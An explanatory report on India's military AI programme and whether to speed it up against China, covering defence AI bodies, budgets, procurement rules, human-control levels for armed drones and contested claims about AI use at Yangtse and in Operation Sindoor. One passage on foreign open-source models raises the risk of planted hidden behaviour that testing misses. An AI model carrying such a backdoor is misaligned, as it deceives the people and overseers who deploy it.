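# Should India speed up military AI and autonomous systems to counter China's lead?

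## How India organises, funds and buys military AI

Armed forces use military AI, software that learns from data or reasons over it, for tasks ranging from aircraft maintenance to targeting. India's defence ministry began to organise for it in 2018. Since then, Indian officers, officials, analysts and companies have disagreed about how fast the forces should adopt it for drones, surveillance and targeting, and about how much machines should do without human approval. Many hold a mix of views, so an officer may want thousands of drones quickly and still insist that a human decide on each strike.

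India has two rivals to consider, China and Pakistan. It contests a long Himalayan border with China. In February 2026, Lt. General Dinesh Singh Rana, chief of the Strategic Forces Command, told a summit that the Army had used predictive AI tools there in December 2022, against a Chinese attempt to overwhelm Indian positions at Yangtse, near Tawang (Joshi, 2026, *AI in Modern Warfare*). This is the military's own account, and observers had previously assumed that warning of the attempt came from the United States. Pakistan lies to the west. In 2021 drones dropped two bombs on the Indian Air Force base at Jammu, which a 2022 article on the government portal INDIAai called a wake-up call. The same article cited a Pakistani Air Force video about plans to buy armed drones from Turkey and China, so India may face Chinese equipment on both borders.

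### Degrees of human control

Suppose a surveillance drone patrols a mountain road near the border, and its onboard software picks out vehicles in the video. With a human *in the loop*, the software marks a truck and an operator must approve before the drone follows it. With a human *on the loop*, the drone follows trucks on its own while the operator watches and can call it off. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody has any part in the choice once the system is running.

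The drone becomes an autonomous weapon if the Army fits it with a warhead and it then selects and attacks trucks without human action after activation. Diplomats call this a lethal autonomous weapons system, or LAWS. An armed drone whose operator must approve every strike falls outside the definition, however advanced its software. A drone that attacks unless a human supervisor stops it is still covered.

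In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, Gowri (2025) treats the three arrangements as stages. People begin in the loop, where they also supply training data and check the software's output. They move to supervision as the software becomes more accurate, and step out of the loop when they have enough confidence in its performance and safety. Gowri does not specify how much confidence is enough or who decides.

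### The task force and the bodies it produced

In early 2018 the defence ministry set up a task force under N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata conglomerate. It reported that June. A ministerial reply to Parliament of March 2022, which Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects* reproduces, lists its main recommendations. The task force wanted a high-level council and a project agency, an office to manage military data, larger data centres, a network of test beds, and AI courses in every defence training institute. It also wanted ₹1,000 crore a year for five years. (A crore is ten million, so this is ₹10 billion a year.)

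On 8 February 2019, the ministry adopted the task force's proposed structure in an order creating the Defence AI Council (DAIC) and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA). According to the law firm ELP's summary of the order, the ministry set aside ₹100 crore a year for five years, a tenth of what the task force had asked for.

The defence minister chairs DAIC, whose members include the three service chiefs, the defence secretary and people from industry and academia. It gives guidance on the operating framework, policy changes and structural support. DAIPA is meant to carry out that guidance. It sets standards for developing and delivering AI projects, writes the operating procedures, makes intellectual property policy and provides for selecting strategic partners. ELP does not list ordering equipment among DAIPA's powers, and orders still go through the ordinary purchasing system. Gowri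 adds that the arrangement rests on internal practice, with no penalties for a service or company that ignores it.

The Secretary for Defence Production heads DAIPA, and the same department oversees the state-owned arms manufacturers, known as defence public sector undertakings. These companies carried out much of the early programme, and each received an AI roadmap with its own list of projects. The armed services appointed data management officers and formed a joint working group on AI. OpenGov Asia reported that the Army opened an AI centre at its telecommunication engineering college in January 2022.

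The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research arm, does most of the research. Three of its laboratories specialise in AI and related fields, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022): the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bengaluru, and two "young scientist" laboratories, one for AI and one for cognitive technology. The ministry told Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that every DRDO laboratory now has an AI cell, according to the committee's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). Their work includes a portable device that translates spoken Mandarin offline, a system that recognises disguised faces, software that classifies underwater sounds, and an armament laboratory's module for detecting, tracking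 and locking on to targets.

In India's best-known display of military AI, the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products at an exhibition in New Delhi on 11 July 2022. State companies, private firms, universities and research organisations had developed the products, which ranged from unmanned vehicles to speech transcription and intrusion detection.

### From a stated need to an order

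If the Army wants the drone on the mountain road to tell military trucks from civilian ones, that need should first appear in a plan. The Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap of 2025, which the joint-service Integrated Defence Staff drew up with DRDO, industry and academics, sets out what the forces expect to need over 15 years, including uses of AI. Such a roadmap does not commit the forces to buy anything. In October 2026 the Chief of Defence Staff, General N S Raja Subramani, told manufacturers that the forces, for their part, were to add a clear signal of demand for the next five to seven years, according to Business Standard's *Build first, sell later* (2026).

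If nobody makes the product yet, the Army can turn to Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), the ministry's scheme for funding start-ups and small firms. The Army states the problem, firms propose solutions, and the winners receive money to develop theirs. A companion scheme, ADITI, funds work on critical and strategic technologies. By March 2026 iDEX had engaged 676 firms and innovators and signed 551 design and development contracts, according to the Press Information Bureau's *The Defence Decade* (2026). These contracts cover all kinds of defence technology but pay only for a design or prototype, not a fleet, and start-ups complain that orders do not follow.

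Purchases in quantity go through the Defence Acquisition Procedure (DAP), the rulebook for capital purchases, last reissued in 2020. One chapter covers software-heavy projects, including those where AI output is the main thing delivered. The truck-recognition software would probably fall under that chapter if bought separately, but a drone with the software inside would be an equipment purchase. Either way, a large purchase first needs an Acceptance of Necessity, the Defence Acquisition Council's formal agreement that the forces need the item. Tendering, evaluation and the contract follow. Nishanth P, in *India reserves major defence acquisitions for local industry*, a September 2026 report for the defence publisher Janes, notes that an Acceptance of Necessity is only the first stage and that the rest can take several years. Announcements of "cleared" purchases are therefore easy to misread.

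Smaller purchases can go through a shorter approval process. New rules released in June 2026 let the services' commanders approve running purchases that total more than ₹1.25 lakh crore (₹1.25 trillion) a year, and doubled their spending powers for research and replacing imports, as ANI's *Rajnath Singh Releases DFPDS-2026 for Rs 1.25 Lakh Crore Defence Boost* (2026) reported. Later that month, DRDO also received new financial powers, with specific provision for trials and testing, according to The Pioneer's *Defence Minister Rajnath Singh unveils DFP-2026 to boost DRDO efficiency* (2026).

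Delays begin early because the forces usually fix detailed requirements before industry starts building. That suits a warship better than software, since a specification for recognising trucks may be out of date before the tender closes. Gowri writes that late deliveries of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, also leave the forces with equipment that is obsolete on arrival. The ministry told the parliamentary committee that military data is fragmented, often classified and in no standard form, so even with a contract, the developers of our drone might wait months for usable images of trucks.

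Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) cites an American think tank's estimate that Ukraine took about 11 years on average to acquire a new capability before the 2022 invasion and now takes 18 months. Ukraine did this during a war, with a separate budget and simplified rules for drones and software, so India could not simply adopt the same timeline. Indian legislators also worry about slow procurement, and in March 2026 Parliament's defence committee said that any procurement procedure should include a timeline for delivery, as Lokmat Times' *Defence procurement procedure should have timeline for delivery* reported.

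The ministry's main answer is a new rulebook, DAP 2026, published in draft on 10 February 2026. According to Nishanth P, in *Special Report*, the draft cites AI and drones among its reasons for faster buying and quicker upgrades. It would introduce "spiral" design, in which the forces accept a first version and improve it in later batches, and it would change trials and the financial and experience criteria for bidders. India would also own the source code, the critical design data and the authority to upgrade. This ownership may be the most important change for AI, because a service that cannot alter its drones' software must go back to the seller whenever an enemy changes its camouflage. The draft also cuts the purchase categories from five to four and raises the required Indian content from 50% to 60% in one of them, according to Aviation Space India. The higher threshold serves self-reliance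 but could slow AI purchases, because India depends on imported processors, as the ministry concedes.

The draft was not yet in force at the time of the latest report. The government's paper of 17 June 2026 listed it as a draft, and on 10 November Business Standard described the 2020 procedure as the one governing purchases.

### The money

India publishes no single figure for military AI. What exists is a set of allocations, most of which cover much else besides.

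Defence research and development receives ₹29,100 crore (roughly $3 billion) in 2026-27, under 4% of the ₹785,000 crore defence budget. This money funds missiles and hypersonic engines as well as software. The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds* puts DRDO's funding in the previous year at ₹26,816 crore. The Standing Committee on Defence puts capital spending, the part of the budget that buys equipment, at about ₹219,300 crore.

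| Allocation | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fund the task force proposed | ₹1,000 crore a year | five years | Indian Defence Industries |
| AI fund in the 2019 order | ₹100 crore a year | five years | ELP |
| iDEX, all technologies | ₹498.78 crore in total | 2021-22 to 2025-26 | Press Information Bureau |
| ADITI, all technologies | ₹750 crore in total | 2023-24 to 2025-26 | Press Information Bureau |
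| Extra fund for "deep-tech" projects | ₹500 crore in total | approved by December 2025 | The Tribune |
| Defence research and development | ₹29,100.25 crore | 2026-27 | Press Information Bureau |

The ₹100 crore a year is the only one of these sums that the government set aside for AI alone. It is small compared with the ₹73.9 crore sanctioned for a single signals-intelligence project at DRDO's Bengaluru centre, according to Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019). The 2019 order and the government's 2022 statement give only what the ministry earmarked, not what DAIPA spent. Actual spending on military AI must be higher than ₹100 crore a year, because DRDO and the services pay for projects from their own budgets, but nobody outside the ministry can say by how much.

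### Announced, trialled, fielded

The newest dated official count of completed AI projects is from August 2022. The ministry told Parliament that state companies had completed 40 of 70 projects by 1 August, up from 26 of 61 reported in March. The policy institute IMPRI counts 106 projects identified and 40 products developed but gives no date. If its figures are later, the number of projects grew by half while the number of finished products did not change. The replies to Parliament do not define "completed", so a completed product may not be in use by any regiment. The same may be true of the 75 products at the 2022 exhibition.

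Much of the military AI reported in the news is still at the research or approval stage. The ministry's evidence to Parliament lists lethal autonomous weapons among its areas of research and development but gives no further details about them, according to ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens' crime risk* (2026). On 26 October 2026 the government cleared proposals to buy long-range "kamikaze" drones, which destroy themselves on impact, according to The New Indian Express' *Centre clears defence procurement worth Rs 2.12 lakh crore* (2026). The Army aims to integrate AI fully into its operations by 2027, according to The Tribune's *India AI summit gives a glimpse of artificial intelligence systems in use*.

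Other systems have reached trials. DRDO says one of its missile laboratories has field-tested AI for missile applications. IG Defence's one-way attack drone, KAL, flew in trials at the Pokhran range in September 2026, though a trial of an airframe reveals little about its software. The Army showed a swarm of 75 drones flying simulated missions at its 2021 parade.

India is known to have bought or used fewer military AI systems than it has exhibited. Joshi records that the Army acquired its first offensive drone swarm in February 2023, with support from the start-up NewSpace Research and Technologies, and that the Air Force has contracted Veda Aeronautics for 200 AI-powered swarm drones, though the contract does not show that they have been delivered. The Army also says that it used AI tools for intelligence and weather forecasting during Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May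 2025. When the parliamentary committee asked which AI applications the forces currently use for surveillance, intelligence and warfare, the ministry named only face recognition and the translation of speech and text, and said that tools for analysing data after missions were still under development. The ministry may have left out classified systems, but the applications it named are much more modest than those exhibited.

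## Why many officers and analysts want India to move faster

People who want India to move faster point to China's lead in military AI. They argue that AI shortens the time between detecting a target and striking it, so a slower army may lose its weapons before it can use them. Pakistan can obtain Chinese systems, which could bring China's advantage to India's western border as well. They conclude that delay weakens India's ability to deter both countries by persuading them that an attack would fail or bring losses greater than any gains.

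Suppose the surveillance drone on our mountain road films a Chinese rocket launcher pulling over. An operator has to notice it, an analyst has to check it against other reports, and an officer has to choose an artillery battery and send it the coordinates. If that takes 40 minutes and the launcher leaves after 20, the battery fires at an empty road. Software that flags the launcher at once and matches it with intercepted radio signals might cut the delay to five minutes, even if an officer still approves the strike.

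Subimal Bhattacharjee, a technology adviser, made the most urgent case in NDTV's *'AI-Enabled' Soldiers*, published during the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Bhattacharjee argues that India could do in five years what might otherwise take two decades. Part of the plan is to add AI to equipment India already owns, such as threat-assessment software in old fighter aircraft. The essay offers no evidence for the five-year figure, and Bhattacharjee once headed the Indian business of General Dynamics, an American arms manufacturer. But Bhattacharjee does not want speed regardless of the risks, and also asks who is responsible for a strike that software recommends.

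Recent tensions on the Chinese border have added to the urgency. In October 2026, the head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police said that confrontations with Chinese troops were continuing in several areas. India's foreign ministry blamed China for departing from established patrolling patterns (Jacob, 2026, *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation*). China replied that its patrols follow the two countries' agreements (Free Press Journal, 2026, *China Responds To Reports Of India-China Border Face-Offs In Arunachal Pradesh*). Senior commanders from both countries then held nearly ten days of talks to calm the Arunachal Pradesh border before winter (Outlook India, 2026, *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border*).

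### Intelligentized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. *A.I. in the Chinese military* (Bommakanti, 2020), a study for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, traces the idea through Chinese defence papers, which describe warfare as developing in stages. Mechanisation brought engines and armour, "informationisation" linked sensors, commanders and weapons through networks, and intelligentization adds software that interprets the information and helps decide what to do. Chinese officials are inconsistent about whether intelligentization is a new stage or part of informationisation.

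Indian planners face a PLA that wants to observe, judge, decide and act faster than its opponent. Bommakanti links this aim to the PLA's move towards "non-contact" warfare, in which accurate long-range fire wins quickly and at low cost. AI would help the PLA find targets for that fire, and India might never get its older weapons close enough to fire back.

A 2017 Chinese state plan also called for an advanced level of AI by 2020, leadership in some technologies by 2025 and world leadership by 2030, across civilian and military uses. Plans and doctrine are good evidence of what China intends, but not of what its units on the Indian border can do.

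### What the PLA has shown and what it has fielded

Much of the equipment described in the 2020 study was experimental. China had turned some obsolete T-59 tanks into uncrewed vehicles, possibly just to test the technology. It was building a test range for uncrewed vessels near the South China Sea and had launched ten experimental satellites designed to grab space debris. Chinese engineers conceded that they were struggling to build a combat vehicle that could identify targets on its own.

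The study's evidence of deployment mostly concerns drones. Bommakanti reports that the GJ-11 stealth attack drone was in service by 2019, and that China had based high-altitude WZ surveillance drones in Tibet and used them during the 2017 standoff with India at Doklam. This shows that China had capable drones near India but little about their AI, because a person can fly such an aircraft remotely. Most of the study's figures stop at 2018.

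A 2021 commentary on Chanakya Forum, an Indian defence site, warned about Chinese propaganda. Chinese state media had celebrated an AI system that beat PLA pilots in simulated dogfights, although an American programme had achieved a similar result months earlier. The commentary also reported that more than 5% of the contracts the PLA awarded in the second half of 2020 were for AI or "intelligent" equipment, including autonomous vehicles and decision-support software. These contracts are better evidence than the simulation because the PLA was paying for the equipment, though some of it may have arrived late or worked badly.

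The Observer Research Foundation returned to the subject in 2023 in a report with Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies, written by Bommakanti, Mohan, Yogesh Joshi and others. In the chapter on AI, Antara Vats finds that China and India were pursuing similar uses, but that China's adoption was much more advanced in speed, volume and variety. In 2022, Lt. General Shantanu Dayal, then a deputy chief of the Army, called the Army's work on AI "very rudimentary."

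In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing, which showed that the machines existed but not how well their software worked. Bhattacharjee wrote in 2026 that the PLA was deploying AI for logistics, drone swarms and battlefield decisions, but named no system, unit or location. These analysts therefore make a stronger case for China's lead in drones and investment than for its use of AI in the units facing India.

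China also has weaknesses. In 2020 Bommakanti listed a shortage of talent, poor technical standards and a weak semiconductor industry. The Communist Party's insistence on central control could also make commanders reluctant to let machines, or junior officers using them, act quickly. A year later Chanakya Forum added that the PLA had published no plan for protecting its networks against false or manipulated data. China still leads, but these weaknesses give India some reason to doubt that the PLA will meet every date in its plans.

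### Money and chips

China spent between $300 million and $2.7 billion on defence AI research in 2018, according to a Georgetown University estimate that Bommakanti cites. The ₹100 crore a year that India's defence ministry set aside in 2019 was worth about $14 million. Even the lowest Chinese figure is about 20 times larger, though this exaggerates the gap because the ₹100 crore was only part of India's spending. China spent about eight times as much as India on research of all kinds.

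Computer chips are a more recent measure. In February 2026, Joshi wrote that the United States had deployed millions of graphics processors and China hundreds of thousands, while India had about 38,000 and expected another 20,000 soon. On these figures, China has between five and 25 times as many as India. Joshi cautions that chip counts indicate computing capacity and speed but not AI quality, since smaller models can sometimes match larger ones and good data also matters.

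The comparison has other limits. It covers whole countries, so it does not show how many chips either army can use. The Indian figure is also close to the size of the government's subsidised pool, so it may leave out private companies' chips. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* (2026) describes Indian computing capacity as severely underused, even at subsidised rates. The Army might still lack chips on its own secure networks, but a drone that recognises trucks needs only a small processor on board and a modest number of chips for training.

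Joshi nonetheless considers second place in military technology unacceptable, though he wants India to choose where it competes.

### The claim about Yangtse

Lt. General Rana said that the Army used predictive tools at Yangtse in December 2022. His statement comes closest to showing that AI has already helped India against China, which would be the best evidence for moving faster. Joshi, who reports the remark, does not explain what the tools predicted, how much warning they gave or what commanders did differently as a result.

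Such software usually learns what is normal in an area and flags changes, such as extra vehicles at a depot or a burst of radio traffic. The Indian military had roughly similar tools by 2023, according to Bommakanti and colleagues. One analysed drone video, built a database of the objects in it and looked for patterns that might reveal the enemy's next move. Others recognised vehicles or detected intruders. Any of these could have helped at Yangtse, but no public account connects them with it.

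Rana's account also conflicts with the 2023 report, in which Yogesh Joshi writes that the Army could deter the Chinese move only because of American surveillance and intelligence shared by the Pentagon. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Indian software could have analysed American images or supported a warning that had already arrived. Joshi wrote his chapter about three years before Rana made his claim, so he could not have considered it. Rana was speaking at a summit where the Army was promoting its AI.

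Either version gives India a reason to move faster. If Indian software provided the warning, the Army has a tool worth extending along the rest of the border. If the warning came from the United States, India depended on another government's willingness to share it and might want its own system before the next crisis.

### The claims about Operation Sindoor

Lt. General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the Army's information systems during Operation Sindoor, said in October 2025 that AI tools had "enhanced surveillance, intelligence, and precision targeting" in the operation. The tools Joshi lists from Sahni's account do quite different jobs, and some may contain little AI.

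The Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System works on intercepted signals. Each type of radar transmits in a recognisable way, so AI trained on past intercepts can suggest which radar is transmitting and help analysts work out where enemy units are. Trinetra, an application linked to the Army's Project Sanjay surveillance network, gives commanders a single operational and intelligence picture. Putting reports on one map is ordinary automation, although AI may help to sort the reports or pick out the important ones. The Army also used predictive models, as well as weather forecasts, which can come from either AI or older physical simulations.

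Akashteer, the Army's automated air-defence network, became better known than any of these. State-owned Bharat Electronics built it to combine readings from many radars, so that a drone detected by three of them appears only once on the screen. It then helps commanders assign the target to a gun or missile crew. Indian officials credited it with helping to stop Pakistani drones and missiles. Armed forces have automated this kind of work with fixed rules for decades, and it can save minutes without software that learns. Akashteer's success is therefore a much stronger argument for connecting radars quickly than for buying more AI.

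To check Sahni's claim, outsiders would need to know how many targets the tools found, how many were false alarms and how long the same work took without them. Joshi gives no such figures, though he thinks the operation significantly validated the Army's plans. The defence ministry's list for the parliamentary committee could have been so much more modest because of secrecy, or because people tend to call any useful software AI after a successful operation.

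### Pakistan's drones and Chinese equipment

Pakistan's own AI programme looked small in 2023. Bommakanti and colleagues describe a presidential initiative from 2018, a centre for AI and computing in Rawalpindi, a national AI centre and a university robotics department. But China was training Pakistani military personnel in AI and building communications infrastructure in the country. In 2020, Bommakanti named Pakistan among the most important markets for Chinese exports of armed autonomous platforms and surveillance AI.

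Pakistan's domestic research is a poor guide to what its forces could field, because an imported drone arrives with its software installed. During the May 2025 fighting, Pakistan flew Chinese-built J-10 fighters. The Indian military said that Pakistan also sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night, and that the first wreckage it examined appeared to be Turkish. So Pakistan has more than one supplier, and India would face a drone threat from the west even if China sold Pakistan nothing more.

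Most such drones need little AI, and their low price is part of the danger. Outlook India's *Modern Warfare Explained* (2026) reported that General N S Raja Subramani, the Chief of Defence Staff, has described the rising cost of missile defence as one of three shifts in modern warfare, with the example of a million-dollar missile used against a $3,000 drone. India cannot afford to fire such missiles hundreds of times a night. Software that separates decoys from armed drones and assigns the easier targets to guns would save missiles. This is a more concrete reason for haste than China's plans for 2030.

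### What commanders say about pace

Raja Subramani has spoken most directly in favour of speed. In a speech on 27 November 2026, he said that any military able to harness AI, adapt quickly and act on it would have a decisive advantage, according to Prokerala's *CDS General Raja Subramani unveils India's blueprint for future warfare* (2026). But he gave equal weight to trained people, and his priorities also included cooperation between the services and self-reliance. AI is only part of what he wants India to speed up. Prokerala's *Long-range strikes, space power to drive India's future wars* (2026) reported that his call for faster modernisation in the same speech was about missiles, rockets and next-generation weapons.

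The Army has moved fastest on drones. General Upendra Dwivedi, its chief until 30 June 2026, said that month that it was putting them into every formation, according to Surendra Singh's *Indian Army prepared for both short and intense conflicts* (2026). The Week's *From Op Sindoor, border readiness to battlefield transformation* (2026) lists the Ashni drone platoons among the new units of his tenure. The Week's *Challenges before new Army chief* (2026) forecast that his successor, General Dhiraj Seth, would speed up modernisation and turn long-term plans into purchases.

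Lt. General Anindya Sengupta, who heads the Army's Central Command, has also called for adaptability and technology-driven forces. Alongside his speech, *Army Central Command Chief on Tech-Driven Warfare* (IANS, 2026) describes work on AI for logistics, with help from a transport university and Microsoft. An army can adopt logistics AI quickly with fewer risks than targeting AI, because a bad prediction sends spare parts to the wrong depot instead of directing fire at the wrong target.

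The Navy and Air Force have been less visible. Joshi saw little of their AI work at the February summit, though he doubted they were idle. He noted that the Air Force had developed programs to identify enemy aircraft and predict what they would do next. At a November seminar, Air Marshal Tejinder Singh, head of the tri-service Integrated Defence Staff, stressed AI's importance for operational readiness, according to Prokerala's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026). In October his headquarters signed a memorandum of understanding with the Indian AI company Sarvam on applications, research, training and decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026), but the agreement is still far from a working system.

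The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, also favours AI but has sounded more cautious than the generals. In July 2026 he said that conventional forces remained indispensable and that resolve and trained soldiers would decide future wars, according to IANS's *AI may shape future wars, but victory will depend on soldiers* (2026). Amar Ujala's *एआई और ड्रोन तकनीक पर सेना का फोकस* (2026) reported that in October he told Army commanders to focus on AI, drones and cyber security, but as part of preparations for the next 20 to 30 years. That is a much longer timetable than those of the Army, which hopes to integrate AI fully by 2027, and Bhattacharjee, who wants a transformation in five years.

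An older disagreement is about what the new equipment can replace. In 2021 General M. M. Naravane, then Army chief, said that technology was becoming a core capability in itself and that large platforms such as tanks and warships would matter relatively less. Yogesh Joshi disputes this in the report by Bommakanti and colleagues, arguing that drones strengthen an army that already coordinates its infantry, armour and artillery well, but cannot hold territory for one that does not.

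### Would the lessons of 2025 apply to China?

Operation Sindoor lasted only a few days, but in a war with China, Chinese forces could jam radio links, attack satellites and keep replacing lost drones for months. Yogesh Joshi points out that Azerbaijan's drones succeeded against poor Armenian air defences, and that Ukraine's early successes owed much to Russian mistakes. Most of India's armed drones in 2023 were propeller-driven and would have been vulnerable in heavily defended airspace. Chanakya Forum wrote that the PLA was investing in AI to jam, blind and hack command and surveillance networks. A tool that worked well in May 2025 might lose access to its data on the first day of a war with China.

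Advocates of speed can reasonably reply that some of Pakistan's equipment is Chinese, so the 2025 fighting was at least a partial test. It also showed whether Indian units could share information and act on it under pressure, which they would have to do against any enemy. Even Yogesh Joshi, who doubts that drones will transform war, recommends swarms and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) for use against Chinese air defences and supply bases. If India does not know how its systems would cope with Chinese jamming, it has good reason to send small numbers to mountain units soon and try jamming the equipment itself. That is a reason for fast trials, but not for buying in bulk whatever worked against Pakistan.

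## Why others want a few priorities and better foundations first

Some Indian analysts accept that China's lead is dangerous but doubt that India can close it by buying more of everything. They want the armed forces to pick a few areas where India could inflict heavy losses on an attacker. They also want India to strengthen what its military AI depends on, such as shared data, up-to-date chips, and drone parts that an enemy cannot withhold. Most still want India to hurry, but they disagree with advocates of speed about what should come first.

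Joshi calls competition with China across every field of AI "unrealistic". He wants India to form strategic partnerships and develop selected "asymmetric" capabilities, which let the weaker side impose losses far greater than its own spending. His essay does not list these capabilities, but the closest example he describes is the Army's offensive drone swarm, which can reportedly strike at least 50 km into enemy territory and home in on moving armour, artillery and bunkers.

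The war in Ukraine is the usual example of a cheap system offsetting a costly one. In *Algorithms are the new ammunition* (2026), Manish Ranjan, an Indian civil servant, writes that a drone costing a few hundred dollars can now destroy armour worth millions. Suppose India sends $500 drones against a $2 million rocket launcher on our mountain road, and only one drone in 50 succeeds. India spends $25,000 to destroy equipment worth 80 times as much. China would also have to pay to protect every launcher with jammers, nets or guns, even if no drone ever came. The drone needs only modest AI, perhaps enough to stay on target for the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the operator's link.

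China can also use cheap drones against Indian vehicles, probably at lower cost, because Chinese factories make many of the parts in Indian drones. Cheap drones would help India most in defence, when the attacker has to bring its vehicles into the open.

An article for the Indian site DRaS argues that India's main weakness is organisation. It describes a "capability-integration gap", in which India has the engineers and start-ups but lacks the shared data, doctrine and institutions to use their work. Its scores for India, China and Pakistan on these points are the author's own estimates, but its ten-year plan is more useful because it gives an order of work. India would spend the first two years on a governing body and a common data system, and the next three putting AI into surveillance and command. Autonomous platforms would come only after year five, by which time Bhattacharjee wants the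 whole transformation finished.

### Data that stays inside each service

Joshi warns that AI models cannot cross-check information unless they have data from all three services. Suppose an Army drone films three covered trucks in a valley, ten minutes after an Air Force aircraft picked up a brief radar signal from the same area. Trucks are common and the signal alone might mean little, but together they suggest a mobile air-defence battery. A model that has only the Army's video will probably label the trucks as ordinary transport, and the next Indian aircraft may fly into the battery's range.

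Besides a link between the two headquarters, the services need to record times, positions and types of equipment in the same way. Otherwise, software may not recognise that two reports describe the same battery and may count it twice. Gowri reports that India's defence and intelligence organisations are all building their AI separately, and calls for common formats and shared infrastructure. Sharing would also keep the services from paying repeatedly for similar software.

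If organisations pool their data, one break-in could expose the secrets of several of them. Gowri's proposed safeguards include encryption, identity checks on every user, and "data diodes", devices that let data travel in only one direction. With a diode, an intelligence agency could send reports to a shared system without opening its own network to intruders.

The ministry has admitted to Parliament that military data is fragmented, which supports this diagnosis. Neither Joshi nor Gowri describes an occasion when separate data caused the forces to miss a target, so the harm is harder to judge. Akashteer shows that India can combine readings from many radars. Rivalry between the services, which Joshi names as one of the things slowing India down, may make it harder to extend this to all three.

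### Late hardware and a young industry

Late delivery limits performance. Suppose the Army specifies a server in 2026 with the best chips then on sale, and receives it in 2029. By then, developers are designing their models for newer chips with more memory. The Army has to use a smaller, older model or run a new one so slowly that it can analyse video from only a few drones at once. Gowri wants projects to be delivered on time and equipment to be upgradable as newer technology comes on sale. Advocates of speed want much the same, so this bottleneck supports faster buying.

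But Indian companies may not be ready to deliver, however quickly the ministry signs contracts. The ministry commissioned a pilot study of autonomous weapons with the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a think tank it funds. One of the main problems it identified was "the gap between our aspirations and the current capabilities of our defence base", according to The Hindu's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India’s aspirations and capabilities*. Samir Kumar Sinha, then the ministry's head of acquisition, told a seminar in January 2025 that both state and private manufacturers were in the early stages of putting AI into military equipment. He said the complexity of autonomous systems and other countries' export controls on AI components were also obstacles.

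This evidence is significant because it comes from the people who do the buying, but the study concerned autonomous weapons, which are among the hardest systems to build. A company that cannot yet make one may still be able to write software that predicts when a truck needs a new gearbox. Sinha also called AI critical to preparing the forces for future conflicts, and did not conclude that India should wait.

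### Foreign models and the Sarvam proposal

According to Gowri, India runs open-source language models on Western cloud services. These models can summarise, translate and answer questions about reports and other documents. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer cannot switch off a copy that the Army keeps on its own servers. The copy might still contain planted behaviour that testing fails to reveal.

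Renting computers from Western cloud companies may be the greater danger, because a company could suspend the service during a crisis or its government could demand the data. Drones that analyse video on board would not have this problem. Gowri wants Indian models on an independent national cloud, but does not say which organisations use the Western services or whether they put classified material there.

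Foreign developers may also object to how an army uses their models. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) discussed India's plans alongside the dispute over AI's role in war between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Ranjan calls an imported algorithm "a loyalty you cannot inspect" and wants India to stock, test and refresh its own algorithms as it does ammunition.

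The ministry has discussed an Indian alternative. In April 2026, officials said that the Bengaluru company Sarvam and other Indian AI laboratories were in advanced talks about a ₹300 crore defence AI centre, according to Telecomlive's *Art of AI war*, though *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub* (Kaur, 2026) described progress as early-stage. Companies, researchers and the forces would work together at the centre to build and test tools for surveillance, intelligence and efficiency. It still appears to be a proposal. The memorandum of understanding that the Integrated Defence Staff signed with Sarvam in October partly overlaps with it, but such agreements do not usually commit anyone to pay for a centre.

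The Press Information Bureau puts public support for Sarvam, in money and computing, at ₹246.72 crore. That is a modest sum, about a tenth of the $300 million that Sarvam was trying to raise from investors, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam*. The government was expected to receive the 1–2% stake in return for computing support. If the centre goes ahead, the government could be Sarvam's funder, part-owner and customer at once, which might make it harder to reject a poor product.

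Sarvam specialises in language and speech, especially Indian languages. Its models could help analyse intercepted calls and large numbers of reports, but recognising a launcher from the air requires a different kind of model and thousands of military images.

### What the drone makers want

India's drone makers agree the foundations are weak, but say they need orders to pay for better ones. In June 2026 Smit Shah, president of the industry body Drone Federation India, said the next round of tactical drone purchases might exceed ₹20,000 crore (more than $2 billion), according to The New Indian Express' *Record USD 2 billion drone procurement to boost defence preparedness planned* (2026). Recent purchases of this class came to about ₹3,000 crore. IANS's *Drones, indigenisation, increasing capex drive multi‑year boom in India’s defence sector* (2026) gave a lower estimate of the opportunity,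 ₹12,000 to ₹14,000 crore.

*India bets big on domestic drones for future warfare* (Krishnan, 2026) lists Adani Group, Tata Advanced Systems, Larsen & Toubro and the smaller firms ideaForge and Asteria Aerospace among the companies in line for the orders. All would profit from bigger and faster purchases, and Shah's job is to speak for the industry.

In early December the industry was still waiting for most of this money. IANS's *India's defence drone industry gains momentum* (2026) described the large orders as anticipated, although manufacturers had already expanded their factories and testing facilities. One big contract came in August, when Tata Advanced Systems and NIBE won about ₹1,577 crore of Army business for loitering munitions and related equipment. The Army's two emergency contracts after Operation Sindoor, for loitering munitions and small surveillance drones, were much smaller,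 at ₹295 crore in total, according to DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025). Majumdar's *Indian Army to procure domestically manufactured UAVs for ISR* reported two contracts that ideaForge announced one November, worth ₹75 crore and ₹30 crore.

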